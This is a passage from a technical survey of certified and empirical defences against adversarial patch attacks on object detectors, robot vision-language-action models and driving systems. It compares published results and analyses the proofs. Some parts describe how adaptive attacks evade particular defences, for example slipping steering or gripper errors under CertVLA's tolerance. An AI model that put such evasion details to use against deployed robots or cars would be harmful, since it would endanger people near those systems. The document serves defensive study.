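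The paper also presents a stricter version that certifies the usual measure of fit. Boxes far from the mask's edge should hardly change from copy to copy, so this version handles them separately and removes one only if another box fits it closely. The proof covers only patches far from the object. With YOLOR, this version certified a fit above 0.5 for 48.3% of Pascal VOC objects and 37.8% of MS-COCO objects.

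### How many objects have a certificate

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues tested both defences with YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the image. They call a patch "over" the object if it overlaps the object's box, "far" if the gap between them is more than a tenth of the image's height and width, and "close" otherwise. They set the confidence threshold so that the system found 80% of objects on clean images for Pascal VOC and KITTI, and 60% for MS-COCO.

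| Certified recall | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| Pascal VOC, ObjectSeeker without class labels | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| Pascal VOC, ObjectSeeker with class labels | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| MS-COCO, DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| MS-COCO, ObjectSeeker without class labels | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| MS-COCO, ObjectSeeker with class labels | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
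| KITTI, DetectorGuard | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI, ObjectSeeker without class labels | 82.6% | 49.0% | 10.3% |
| KITTI, ObjectSeeker with class labels | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

DetectorGuard never certifies the class label, so a fair comparison uses the version of ObjectSeeker that ignores labels. ObjectSeeker has the higher certified recall in every case. Protecting the label as well lowers its certified recall by at most 3.5 percentage points.

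Certificates for classifiers usually allow the patch to be anywhere in the image. The last column is comparable to them, because Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues found that certified recall against all positions was the same as against patches over the object. By that standard, ObjectSeeker protects between a tenth and a fifth of objects. The share is low partly because 47.2% of the MS-COCO objects are smaller than the patch, and an attacker can often cover such an object completely.

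ObjectSeeker's certified recall on KITTI (82.3%) is higher than its recall on clean images (80%) because a box counts towards clean recall only if it fits the object closely, while any overlap is enough for a certificate. On Pascal VOC, averaging certified recall over overlap thresholds instead of using only $T=0$ lowers it from 58.9% to about 34.5% for far patches, and from 18.0% to 4.4% for patches over the object.

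Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image lowered certified recall for patches over the object but hardly changed it for close and far patches. Shape also had little effect. Certified recall on Pascal VOC stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%, even for patches over the object, when rectangles covering 1% of the image ranged from 16 times as wide as tall to 16 times as tall as wide. ObjectSeeker can usually hide a wide, flat patch, the kind that defeats vertical bands, with a horizontal line above or below it.

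For two patches, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues combined masks in pairs, starting from 40 masks instead of 120. On 200 Pascal VOC images, with two patches each covering 0.5% of the image, certified recall was 51.7%, 24.6% and 5.1% for the far, close and over patch positions. They checked only one in 2,500 pairs of patch positions, so these figures are estimates and don't prove robustness for every pair.

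ObjectSeeker is slow because it runs the detector 121 times, whereas DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as an undefended detector. Using only ten lines in each direction reduces ObjectSeeker's runs to 41. With this setting, a 1,280-pixel image took 771 milliseconds on one graphics processor and 117 on eight. Shrinking the images to 640 pixels reduced the time on eight processors to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second, while certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%. These recall figures seem to be for far patches, the easiest case. Below about 20 times the computation of an undefended detector, DetectorGuard certified more objects than ObjectSeeker.

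### Certified and empirical defences in the same tests

In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues compared the two certified defences with nine empirical ones under a published attack called T-SEA, which hides people. They measured the average precision for people with one patch in the image. These are the results for the two certified defences, the undefended detectors and four of the empirical defences:

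| Defence | Type | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.2% | 43.7% |
| DetectorGuard | certified | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| ObjectSeeker | certified | 69.2% | 71.5% |
| SAC | empirical | 61.9% | 67.4% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | empirical | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| PAD | empirical | 86.6% | 84.7% |
| NutNet | empirical | 87.4% | 86.1% |

NutNet did best on both detectors. It uses a network trained to reconstruct small blocks of normal images and treats any block the network reconstructs badly as part of a patch. On YOLOv3, seven of the nine empirical defences beat ObjectSeeker. Someone who expects only known attacks would have good reason to choose NutNet, which also took 71 milliseconds per image.

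Average precision puts ObjectSeeker at a disadvantage because the system may recover only part of an object. In the bus example, the box from the masked copy shares 20,000 pixels with the true box, and together they cover 42,000. Their intersection over union is therefore 0.48, which is too low to count as a match. Unless merging improves the box, the bus counts as missed and the box as a false detection, although a partial box may be enough for a robot that only has to avoid hitting the bus.

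All the figures in the table, including ObjectSeeker's 69.2%, come from one tested attack, and a stronger one could lower any of them. ObjectSeeker guarantees a minimum, because an object with a certificate stays at least partly detected under every attack within the threat model, but NutNet's 87.4% has no guaranteed minimum. ObjectSeeker's minimum is low for a patch worn by a person, because the patch lies over the object and most objects have no certificate against a patch in that position. An adaptive attack could defeat ObjectSeeker on any object without a certificate.

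The adaptive attacks in the same benchmark substantially bypassed several empirical defences. SAC, which uses a network to find the patch and cut it out, was easy to bypass. An attacker could also bypass Local Gradient Smoothing by making the patch smoother. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of the diffusion process, which makes an attack harder to train. However, DIFFender scored only 69.4% on YOLOv3 under the ordinary attack, about the same as ObjectSeeker. PAD did well against both kinds of attack but took about 30 seconds per image. How defences rank under a known attack is therefore a poor guide to which will withstand an attacker who has studied them.

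In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) report a worse result for ObjectSeeker. They put a patch on every person in the INRIA-Person photographs, so most images contained several patches, whereas ObjectSeeker's threat model allows only one. Over three attacks on the two detectors to which they could apply ObjectSeeker, average precision was 49.7% with it and 70.4% without a defence.

The extra patches cannot fully explain this. ObjectSeeker always returns every box found on the original image, so at the same confidence threshold it should find at least as many objects as the undefended detector. In these tests its average recall was 38%, compared with 65% for the undefended detector. A stricter confidence threshold may partly explain the gap. ObjectSeeker also lowered average precision on clean images by about five points, compared with about one point in its own paper. The result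 shows that settings can matter a great deal, but it does not refute the certificate.

DISPATCH itself is an empirical defence. It regenerates the whole image with a diffusion model and replaces the regions that changed most. Its average precision across three detectors was 89.3% under the same attacks. Ma and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which trained the patch to look the same after regeneration so that it would not be replaced. Under this attack, average precision on YOLOv3 stayed at 84% or above.

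However, this adaptive attack was weak. Against YOLOv3 with no defence, the ordinary patch lowered average precision to 49.8%, but the adaptive one lowered it only to between 76% and 86%. Ma and colleagues found that the aim of hiding people conflicted with the aim of surviving regeneration. They did not train a patch directly on the detector's output after regeneration. That would be closer to the attack through the cleaning step that broke Local Gradient Smoothing on classifiers, so the test does not rule out a stronger attack.

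Only empirical defences exist so far against creating attacks. Ma and colleagues tested five defences on 873 photographs of real printed patches from the APRICOT dataset, leaving out ObjectSeeker because it addresses only hiding attacks. Patches meant to produce any false object succeeded 42.4% of the time without a defence and 24.8% of the time with DISPATCH, the best result among the five.

The two kinds of defence can be combined. ObjectSeeker's proof holds for any detector that always returns the same boxes for the same image, so the detector could have NutNet built in. Each masked copy of the image must be cleaned separately, after masking, so that the patch cannot influence a copy in which it is hidden. A diffusion-based defence would also need its random choices fixed in advance. The certified recall would have to be measured again, since a cleaning step might mistake the edge of a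 mask for a patch. The main obstacle is time. At 71 milliseconds per image, NutNet would take almost nine seconds to clean all 121 images one after another, and PAD would take about an hour.

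## Robot control and other systems that act over time

A robot's movements change what its cameras show next, so an attack on one image can affect everything that follows. Vision-language-action models follow written instructions in such a loop. They output the next few movements of the arm and gripper based on the current camera images, then receive new images.

Patches work very well against these models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a patch on the model OpenVLA and, without needing access to the weights of its faster and more accurate successor, OpenVLA-OFT, used the patch unchanged against it. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the patch reduced the success rate from 98.25% to 5.75% without hiding any of the objects. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a patch covering 11% of the image controlled the direction of a simulated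 robot's movement 94% of the time.

### Continuous actions and lasting effects

Proofs for classifiers depend on whether predicted labels match. A robot's action is a list of numbers, and a model will almost never output exactly the same list for two masked copies of the same clean image. A defence therefore needs a rule for how close two actions must be, and its certified guarantee can be no stronger than that rule.

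Actions also have effects that outlast the patch. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT with a patch covering 5% of each camera image, removed the patch at a chosen moment and let the model continue. The model outputs movements in chunks of eight, and each chunk takes 0.4 seconds. When the patch was removed after influencing five chunks, or two seconds of movement, the robot completed only 36.2% of the long LIBERO tasks.

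Other disturbances did much less damage. After a randomly coloured patch of the same size, the robot completed 95.7% of the tasks. After random errors as large as those the original patch had caused, it completed 89.9%, and 87.0% when those errors all pushed in one direction. In the failed attempts, the robot had reached positions from which it could not finish in the time allowed, although no object had left the workspace. An alert two seconds late may therefore be of little use, even if the system then removes the patch perfectly.

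### How CertVLA checks an action

*CertVLA*, from August 2026, adapts PatchCleanser's two rounds of covering masks to continuous actions. Let $A_i$ be the chunk of movements that the model outputs under mask $i$, and $A_{i,j}$ the chunk under masks $i$ and $j$ together. The distance between two chunks is an average,

$$d(A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{k,v}\;\frac{|A_{kv}-B_{kv}|}{\max(u_v-B_{kv},\;B_{kv}-l_v)},$$

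where $k$ runs over the movements the robot makes before it consults the model again, and $v$ over the values that describe each movement. Value $v$ may lie anywhere from $l_v$ to $u_v$, so the divisor is the largest change from $B$ that this range allows. If a value can lie between −1 and 1 and $B$ has 0.2, the furthest possible value is 1.2 away, so a change to 0.5 counts as 0.3/1.2, or 0.25.

The tolerance comes from episodes without an attack, where an episode is one attempt at a task. Calibration has three steps:

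1. In one set of clean episodes, measure $d(A_{i,j},A_i)$ for every pair of masks each time the robot consults the model. Let $Q_{i,j}$ be the 95th percentile for that pair. Pairs that often hide something important get a larger allowance.
2. In a separate set of $n$ clean episodes, give each episode the score
$$S=\max_q\,\min_i\,\max_j\,\frac{d(A_{i,j},A_i)}{Q_{i,j}},$$
where $q$ runs over the times the robot consults the model. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to $Q_{i,j}$ to avoid division by zero.)
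3. Sort the scores and set the threshold $\tau$ to the one in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. The defender chooses $\alpha$, the share of clean episodes that may fail the check.

The score $S$ is the smallest threshold at which, every time the robot queries the model, at least one first mask agrees with all the second masks.

In use, CertVLA goes through the first masks in order. It accepts $A_i$ if $d(A_{i,j},A_i)\le\tau Q_{i,j}$ for every second mask $j$, and the robot carries out the first action to pass. If none passes, the robot carries out the action with the lowest disagreement found so far, and the whole episode loses its certificate.

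### What CertVLA proves and what it assumes

Suppose the patch fits within the assumed square, and let $j^*$ be a mask that hides it. Under masks $i$ and $j^*$, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, so $A_{i,j^*}$ is exactly what the model would have output under those masks without an attack. CertVLA accepts $A_i$ only after comparing it with every $A_{i,j}$, including this one. Therefore

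$$d(A_{i,j^*},A_i)\le\tau Q_{i,j^*}.$$

This holds whatever the patch contains, even if the patch changes or moves between checks. It also holds even though the images the defence receives may already contain a patch, a situation Zhou and colleagues address for classifiers.

However, the accepted action $A_i$ can come from a copy in which the patch is visible. An attacker can then steer the robot anywhere within the tolerance. Because the distance is an average, it can also be small when one value has a large error. Suppose the robot makes eight movements of seven values each, $Q_{i,j}$ is 0.04 and $\tau$ is 1.5, which gives a tolerance of 0.06. The gripper could be fully open instead of fully closed for three movements, and this would add only 3/56, or about 0.054, which is below the tolerance.

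Small errors can also add up. The proof compares each action with what the model would do from the robot's current position, not with the path the robot would have taken without the patch. Wu and colleagues found that the errors caused by their patch pointed in similar directions from one chunk to the next, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 on the long tasks, against 0.37 for a random patch. An attacker could try to push every action in the same direction while staying within the tolerance, though the model may correct some of the drift when it sees new images.

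The robot has one fixed camera and one on its wrist, so a patch on the table will usually appear at different places in the two images. The proof also requires a single mask setting that hides the patch in both. If 64 masks cover each image, allowing every combination takes 64 × 64, or 4,096, settings.

None of this proves that the robot completes its task. For that, *CertVLA* assumes dual-mask rollout correctness, which means that the robot succeeds whenever every action in an episode is within tolerance of a clean prediction under some pair of masks. PatchCleanser's corresponding condition is that the model labels 666 masked copies correctly, which anyone can check on a labelled image. *CertVLA*'s assumption covers every path that small errors could produce, so it cannot be checked in the same way. A single episode that passes every check but fails the task would disprove the assumption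 for that task. The main results count the episodes that pass every check and succeed, but not those that pass and still fail the task.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

*CertVLA* tested four models on LIBERO's four groups of ten tasks. It used published patch attacks, including the one by Lu and colleagues, and the attack from *Tex3D* (2026), which repaints an object's surface. It does not report results for undefended models, so the first two columns of figures come from *Tex3D*. π0 and π0.5 are robot models from the company Physical Intelligence.

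| Success rate | No attack, no defence | Texture, no defence | Texture, defended | Texture, certified | Patch, defended | Patch, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75.9% | 11.9% | 70.25% | 56.25% | 94% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 24.0% | 78% | 76.75% | 94% | 94% |
| π0 | 95.4% | 28.2% | 84% | 62.5% | 83.5% | 61.75% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 30.7% | 94.5% | 88.5% | 90.75% | 76.5% |

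"Certified" means that the robot succeeded and passed every check. Some results are below the averages. Under the texture attack, for example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 40% of the long tasks. The OpenVLA row compares different models, because CertVLA retrained OpenVLA on images with two masks. This may explain why the retrained model did better under a patch attack than the original did without one.

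The certified rates in the table come from episodes under particular attacks, so unlike a classifier's certified accuracy, they do not cover every allowed patch. A different patch could lower them, even to zero, without contradicting the theorem. A stronger check could require every first mask to agree with every second mask on a single clean image. No patch could then prevent a pass, because the first mask that hides the patch would still agree with every second mask. CertVLA's calibration requires only one first mask to agree, and that mask may leave the patch visible. To cover a whole episode, even the stronger check would have to hold in every position an attack could lead the robot to.

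The main experiments use a calibration level of $\alpha=0.5$, which guarantees only that a clean episode passes with a probability of at least one half. With 99 calibration episodes, $\tau$ is the 50th smallest score, so 49 of those clean episodes fail if no two scores are equal. Setting $\alpha=0.05$ would certify far more clean episodes, but the looser tolerance would weaken the guarantee about each action.

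If the scores are all different, this kind of calibration should pass about half of new clean episodes. Attacked episodes should pass less often, because an attack leaves fewer first masks that agree with all the others. Yet OpenVLA-OFT succeeded and passed in 94% of episodes with a patch. This may be because the calibration set was small or because its episodes differed from the test episodes, for instance by being longer. A pass rate for clean test episodes would help explain the high figure, but the results table does not include one.

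For textures, the guarantee also requires the whole visible texture to fit within the assumed square in each camera view. An object 25 pixels wide at a distance of 30 centimetres is about 38 pixels wide at 20 centimetres and 75 at 10. In CertVLA's tests with varied masks, the allowed patch was 38 pixels wide, so such an object would exceed the limit as the wrist camera approached during a grasp. CertVLA does not measure the attacked area, so an episode can count as certified when the outputs for the masked copies agree, even if the texture is too large for the proof to apply.

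The real-robot test used π0.5 on one pick-and-place task, with ten trials in each condition. The robot succeeded nine times without an attack, four times with a printed patch, and six times with both the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified. If the defence had no effect, chance alone would put at least six of the ten successes under attack in the defended trials about one time in three. The test shows that the method runs on a real robot, but gives little evidence that it helps.

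### RECLAIM, a defence without a certificate

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) looks for the patch and edits it out of the image. To locate the patch, it uses the model's attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of the image. A patch tends to attract attention, but so do the robot's arm and gripper. RECLAIM therefore uses the positions of the robot's joints to calculate where the arm and gripper should appear, and gives those areas less weight.

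RECLAIM then tries nine local edits on each suspicious region, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and increase the model's confidence in its next action. At least two different kinds of edit must also leave similar attention over the rest of the image. RECLAIM keeps the chosen edit for up to 20 movements before searching again.

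Without a defence, OpenVLA failed in all 240 episodes under the main patch attack. With RECLAIM it succeeded in 52.9% of episodes, and with PAD, one of the strongest empirical defences in the object-detection benchmark, in 40.8%. Under three other attacks, its success rate with RECLAIM ranged from 38.3% to 54.6%. RECLAIM helped a second model, NORA, much less, raising its success rate from 37.1% to 40.1%.

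Without a patch, RECLAIM had little effect on overall success, which went from 68.75% to 67.5%, but success on the long tasks fell from 50% to 30%. RECLAIM also lowered success from 67.9% to 59.2% when a plain grey square, which is harmless to the undefended model, was in view.

Zhu and colleagues made the patches in advance, without designing them to defeat RECLAIM. An adaptive attacker could train a patch to change the robot's actions while attracting little attention. RECLAIM's 52.9% is not directly comparable with CertVLA's 94% for OpenVLA, because RECLAIM leaves the model unchanged and CertVLA retrains it.

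RECLAIM needs much less computation than CertVLA. It averaged 549 milliseconds per movement, against 265 for OpenVLA alone, although each full search took almost six seconds. With an 8-by-8 grid of masks, CertVLA needs at least 66 runs of the model per check: one on the original image, one with the first mask and 64 with a second mask. These would take over 17 seconds if run one after another at 265 milliseconds each. Faster models and parallel processing would reduce this time, but checks in which many first masks fail need more runs.

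### Certifying the outcome of an episode

CertVLA's certificate is lost as soon as one check fails, which is more likely in longer tasks. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the longest LIBERO tasks allowed 520 movements, or 65 checks for a model that outputs eight movements at a time. If each check independently had a 99% chance of passing, only 52% of episodes of that length would be certified.

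A certificate for the final result could tolerate some wrong actions. In the game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters when the ball is near the paddle but hardly at all when it is far away. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proved such a certificate for agents that collect a reward, such as points in a game.

Their agent adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to what it observes at every step. The attacker may change the observations by a total of $B$ over the whole episode, measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, and may concentrate the changes on the most important steps. If the agent reaches a given reward with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, it does so under attack with a probability of at least

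$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $p=0.95$ and $B=\sigma$, this is 0.74.

Ordinary randomised smoothing does not give this result, because an attacker who watches the agent can adapt each change to the random noise in earlier steps. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attacker can, at worst, do no more harm than one who uses the whole budget on a single value in the first step. *CROP* (2021) and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also give lower bounds on the total reward when the changes to the observations are small.

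As with image classifiers, a patch is far too large a change for bounds of this kind. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) also deals with continuous robot actions, but it tests its guarantee on camera shifts of up to 1 millimetre and 1 degree along each axis, not on patches. Certifying the final outcome against patches without an assumption like CertVLA's would need a new proof.

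### Video, tracking and driving

Driving combines all of these difficulties, and patches can also affect it over time. In a physical test from *Beyond Crash* (2026), one patch shifted a driving model's average steering angle from about 1 degree to −20.5 degrees, another shifted it to +13.1 degrees, and a third brought it back near zero. By switching patches, an attacker could steer the car along a chosen path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on models that plan a car's path from camera images. On one recorded drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made the car leave the road or drive the wrong way.

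There appears to be no patch certificate for video classification, object tracking or a complete driving system. *Smooth-Reduce* (2022) certifies video classifiers against small changes by adding noise to overlapping sections of the clip. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy and Gushchin, 2026) provides a shared benchmark that the field had lacked, with 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. It measures robustness by running attacks rather than by certification.

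Covering masks would extend easily to a video in which the patch stays in one place, because each mask could hide the same area in every frame. If the patch can move freely, the masks must cover every combination of positions. With 36 masks per frame and 16 frames, there are about $8\times10^{24}$ combinations. A vote over frames would not help, since the patch can appear in all of them. CertVLA avoids having to cover combinations across frames by checking only the current images each time.

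Tracking could make up for some missing certificates. Suppose a tracker drops an object after five consecutive frames without a matching box. If it could match every certified box to the right object, the attacker could make it lose an object only when five frames in a row lacked a certificate. But ObjectSeeker guarantees only a box that overlaps the object, and a tracker that compares positions may not match such a box to the previous one. Missing certificates are also likely to come in runs, because an object too small to certify in one frame will usually still be too small in the next.

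The planner, which decides how the car moves, also reacts to objects that the detector falsely reports. Certificates for detectors don't rule out these false boxes, so an attacker might still make the car brake suddenly. The traffic-sign certificates by Saxena and colleagues cover only single images of signs, but a car would also have to find the sign in the scene and combine readings from many frames. When the camera image has no certificate, the car could use depth measurements instead, as Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues suggest. A proof would then have to cover the rule for switching between the two and hold against an attacker who can alter both.

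CertVLA treats everything between image and action as one model, so its approach would avoid certifying each module separately. Researchers could apply the same check to a driving model that plans a path directly from images. The tolerance would have to be small enough to keep the car in its lane, and the check fast enough for traffic, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres every second.

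## Other patches, and attacks that are not patches

Most of the defences described so far assume one patch that fits inside a square of known size. An attacker can violate that assumption with a larger sticker, several stickers, scattered pixels or a faint change to the whole image. Each option adds to the attacks a defence must cover and affects the proofs differently.

### Unknown size

No defence can recover the right answer from a patch that can replace the whole image, and the limit is well below that size. Suppose the attacker may replace either half of an image. Putting the left half of a cat photograph into a dog photograph gives the same picture as putting the right half of the dog photograph into the cat photograph. The system returns one label for that picture, so at most one of the two photographs can have a recovery certificate.

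The same argument applies to smaller patches if two of them can cover everything that distinguishes two images, such as the digits on two speed-limit signs. Every certificate therefore needs a bound on the patch's size, even in ObjectSeeker, whose masks do not depend on that size.

The simplest way to handle an unknown patch size is to assume a large one, but PatchCleanser then certifies fewer images. Xiang and colleagues certified 66.4% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 1% of the image, 59.0% at 3% and 46.1% at 8%. Preparing for a 64-pixel patch (the 8% case) when expecting a 32-pixel one reduces the certified share from 62.1% to 46.1%. Clean accuracy hardly changes, and stays above 80% even with masks built for a patch covering a quarter of the image.

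IBCD, a defence by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, instead estimates the patch's size from the attacked image:

1. Start with masks at least as large as a quarter of the image, the largest patch that IBCD allows. Apply PatchCleanser's two rounds and record the label that one first mask gives under every second mask.
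2. Repeat with smaller masks. As long as some first mask still gives that label under every second mask, treat the masks as at least as large as the patch.
3. Stop when no first mask passes, or when one passes with a different label. Take the last size that worked as the size of the patch.
4. Run PatchCleanser with masks built for this size.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate of the patch's size is large enough, but their proof assumes that the patch misleads the model whenever any of its pixels is visible. They call this the strongest possible patch. An attacker who wants a low estimate would use a more fragile patch, so theirs is not the worst case for estimating size.

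For example, a patch 60 pixels wide might lose its effect when a 40-pixel mask covers its middle. IBCD could then estimate that the patch is at most 40 pixels wide and build masks that do not cover all of it. The final answer might still be right, but PatchCleanser's theorem would no longer guarantee it. The label from step 1 is guaranteed if the clean image meets PatchCleanser's condition for the largest masks. This guarantee is an ordinary certificate against a patch covering a quarter of the image, and only about a fifth of ImageNet images receive it.

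Yang and colleagues also simulate a patch that always misleads the model. For ImageNet patches between 30 and 110 pixels wide, IBCD's average width estimates were 21 to 41 pixels too high. Using the estimate of 85 pixels for a 50-pixel patch lowered PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 53.2% to 31.9%. IBCD can therefore lose many certificates even when its assumption holds, and without that assumption its estimate has no guarantee.

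A sound alternative is to report how certified accuracy changes with patch size. Voting over bands makes this possible without extra runs of the model. Metzen and Yatsura also train BagCert for a range of patch sizes. For CertMask, Lyu and colleagues leave patches of unknown size to future work.

### Other shapes

A long, thin patch can have the same area as a square without fitting inside it. Chiang and colleagues trained networks against squares and then recalculated the certificates for other shapes. On CIFAR-10 with 25 changed pixels, certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares, 30.1% for diamonds, 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangles. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines. Training for one shape can therefore help against another, but each shape needs its own certificate.

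The defender has to choose the shapes of covering masks before running the system. For a patch 64 pixels wide and 16 tall, PatchCleanser's formula gives 36 masks, each 90 pixels wide and 50 tall. An upright patch, 16 pixels wide and 64 tall, does not fit inside any of them. Adding 36 upright masks solves this, but the base model must then give the right label under every pair from the combined set, which requires 2,628 masked copies of the image instead of 666.

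### Several patches

To recover from two patches, PatchCleanser must replace each mask in its proof with a pair of masks. Some pair hides both patches, and adding any second pair must leave the label unchanged. If the first pair misses a patch, one of the second pairs hides both patches and reveals the disagreement between labels. Recovery therefore needs four masks at a time for two patches, and $2N$ for $N$ patches.

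With 36 masks, the number of different sets of four is

$$\binom{36}{4}=58{,}905.$$

The certificate also covers sets in which masks coincide, which brings the total for two patches to 66,711 copies, about 100 times as many as for one patch. For three patches, there are 1,947,792 sets of six masks alone. Accuracy is a problem as well as computation, because the base model has to be right on every copy, and four masks of 64 by 64 pixels can hide a third of a 224 by 224 image.

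Multiple patches can touch too many parts of an image for a voting defence to certify its label. With bands 19 pixels wide, two 32-pixel patches can touch 100 of the 224 bands, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 200 votes, ignoring ties. Two 48-pixel patches can touch 132 bands, more than half, so no image can be certified.

*MRCert* reports measurements for both approaches. To certify images that may already contain a patch, Zhou and colleagues require the base model to give the same label under every set of four masks. This is also the condition for recovering from two patches. The table compares these results with PatchCURE's for one patch, and includes VOT, a defence that votes over parts. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 pixels.

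| Certified accuracy | One 16-pixel patch | Two 16-pixel patches | One 32-pixel patch | Two 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, masks | 63.5% | 38.7% | 53.4% | 15.6% |
| ImageNet, voting | 50.9% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| ImageNette, masks | 97.2% | 87.4% | 93.7% | 66.7% |
| ImageNette, voting | 91.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, masks | 90.0% | 63.3% | 80.9% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10, voting | 76.9% | 56.9% | 68.6% | 28.6% |

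The results for two patches are useful on ImageNette, which has only ten classes, and for small patches on the other datasets. Neither PatchCURE nor VOT certified any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. A version of PatchCURE that uses BagNet certified no images against two patches of any size.

MRCert keeps the computation manageable by applying its masks inside PatchCURE's network. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

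### DorPatch

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) spreads small stickers widely over an image, so no single mask can hide them all. The pattern is designed to keep working when a mask hides part of it. The attack uses full knowledge of the classifier but no knowledge of the defence.

On ImageNet, when DorPatch's stickers covered 3% of the image in total, PatchCleanser's accuracy was between 9.8% and 11.2%, depending on mask size. Against two attacks that put the same number of pixels into a single patch, its accuracy was between 86% and 91%. With 12% of the image covered, DorPatch lowered PatchCleanser's accuracy to 1.0%. In a physical test, He and colleagues pasted printed stickers on two photographs of a street sign and filmed them from different angles and distances. PatchCleanser classified at most 2.4% of the frames correctly.

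Scattered stickers were already a problem before DorPatch. At 12% coverage, the older stop-sign attack lowered PatchCleanser's accuracy to between 17% and 22%, though accuracy stayed at 56% to 63% at 3% coverage. He et al. nevertheless conclude that this attack cannot evade PatchCleanser.

PatchCleanser also certified many of the wrong answers. At 3% coverage, between 38% and 50% of the DorPatch images received a wrong label that passed the check under every pair of masks. These certificates are still true in a narrow sense, because adding one more patch to the received image would not change the answer. But they do not cover the original image, which differs from the received one by many patches. A user who takes a certificate as evidence that nobody has tampered with the image is assuming that an attacker would use only one patch.

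DorPatch therefore does not refute the certificates. He et al. state that they drop the assumption of a bounded patch, and their images fall outside $\mathcal{A}(x)$. The results do show that this assumption poorly describes an attacker who can put stickers wherever they like. Against such an attacker, PatchCleanser's 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet is not a lower bound on its accuracy.

He and colleagues also tried hiding two regions at once, which raised accuracy at 3% coverage only to about 16%. They used a single round of masks, which cannot guarantee recovery, and two masks may not hide all the stickers. They say the full two-round version would take 198,000 runs per image, but that figure counts each set of four masks three times, once for each way of splitting it into two pairs. Running the model on the 66,711 distinct masked copies would be enough, though this would still protect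 against only two patches.

### Scattered pixels

A certificate for DorPatch would have to allow changed pixels anywhere in the image. The sparse, or $\ell_0$, threat model allows this and limits only the number of changed pixels. A certificate for $\rho$ changed pixels also covers every patch, or set of patches, with at most $\rho$ pixels in total.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed a voting proof for attacks that change few pixels. Their method, randomised ablation, preceded their vote over bands. Each vote comes from a copy of the image that shows only $k$ randomly chosen pixels, which such an attack will usually miss.

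An image with $d$ pixels has $\binom{d}{k}$ possible samples of $k$ pixels. If the attacker has changed $\rho$ pixels, $\binom{d-\rho}{k}$ of these samples contain none of them. The chance that a random sample avoids every changed pixel is therefore

$$q=\frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

On those samples, the base model receives the same input from the attacked and clean images. Only the remaining share, $\Delta=1-q$, can produce different labels, so the attack can change the probability of any label by at most $\Delta$. If the right label has probability $p$ on the clean image and $p-\Delta>\tfrac12$, it remains the most probable label under attack.

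An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the method keeps 45 of them and the attacker changes 8, the chance of avoiding all 8 is

$$q=\frac{739}{784}\times\frac{738}{783}\times\cdots\times\frac{732}{777}\approx 0.62.$$

Then $\Delta$ is 0.38, so the right label needs a probability above 0.88. Levine and Feizi estimated this probability from 10,000 random samples, with 95% confidence.

When the method kept 45 pixels of each MNIST image, it classified 96.7% of images correctly, and the median certificate covered 8 changed pixels. The median counts misclassified images as having no certificate. Keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% but lowered the median to 4, because a larger sample is more likely to include a changed pixel. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave 61.0% accuracy and a median of 16 pixels.

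The formula shows why this method cannot replace a patch certificate. With 1,000 pixels kept, $q$ drops below one half at 35 changed pixels, so even a perfect base model could certify no more than 34. Levine and Feizi nearly reached that limit, with a median certificate of 33 pixels among correctly classified images. A 32-by-32 patch has 1,024 pixels, and a sample has about a one-in-a-billion chance of avoiding them all. DorPatch's 3% coverage is about 1,500 pixels, also far above the limit.

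The base model's input also has to show which pixels are missing. Levine and Feizi encoded missing pixels with a value that no real colour has. A competing method filled them with random colours, which made them indistinguishable from real pixels, and its median certified robustness on MNIST was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi.

### Splitting the pixels into groups

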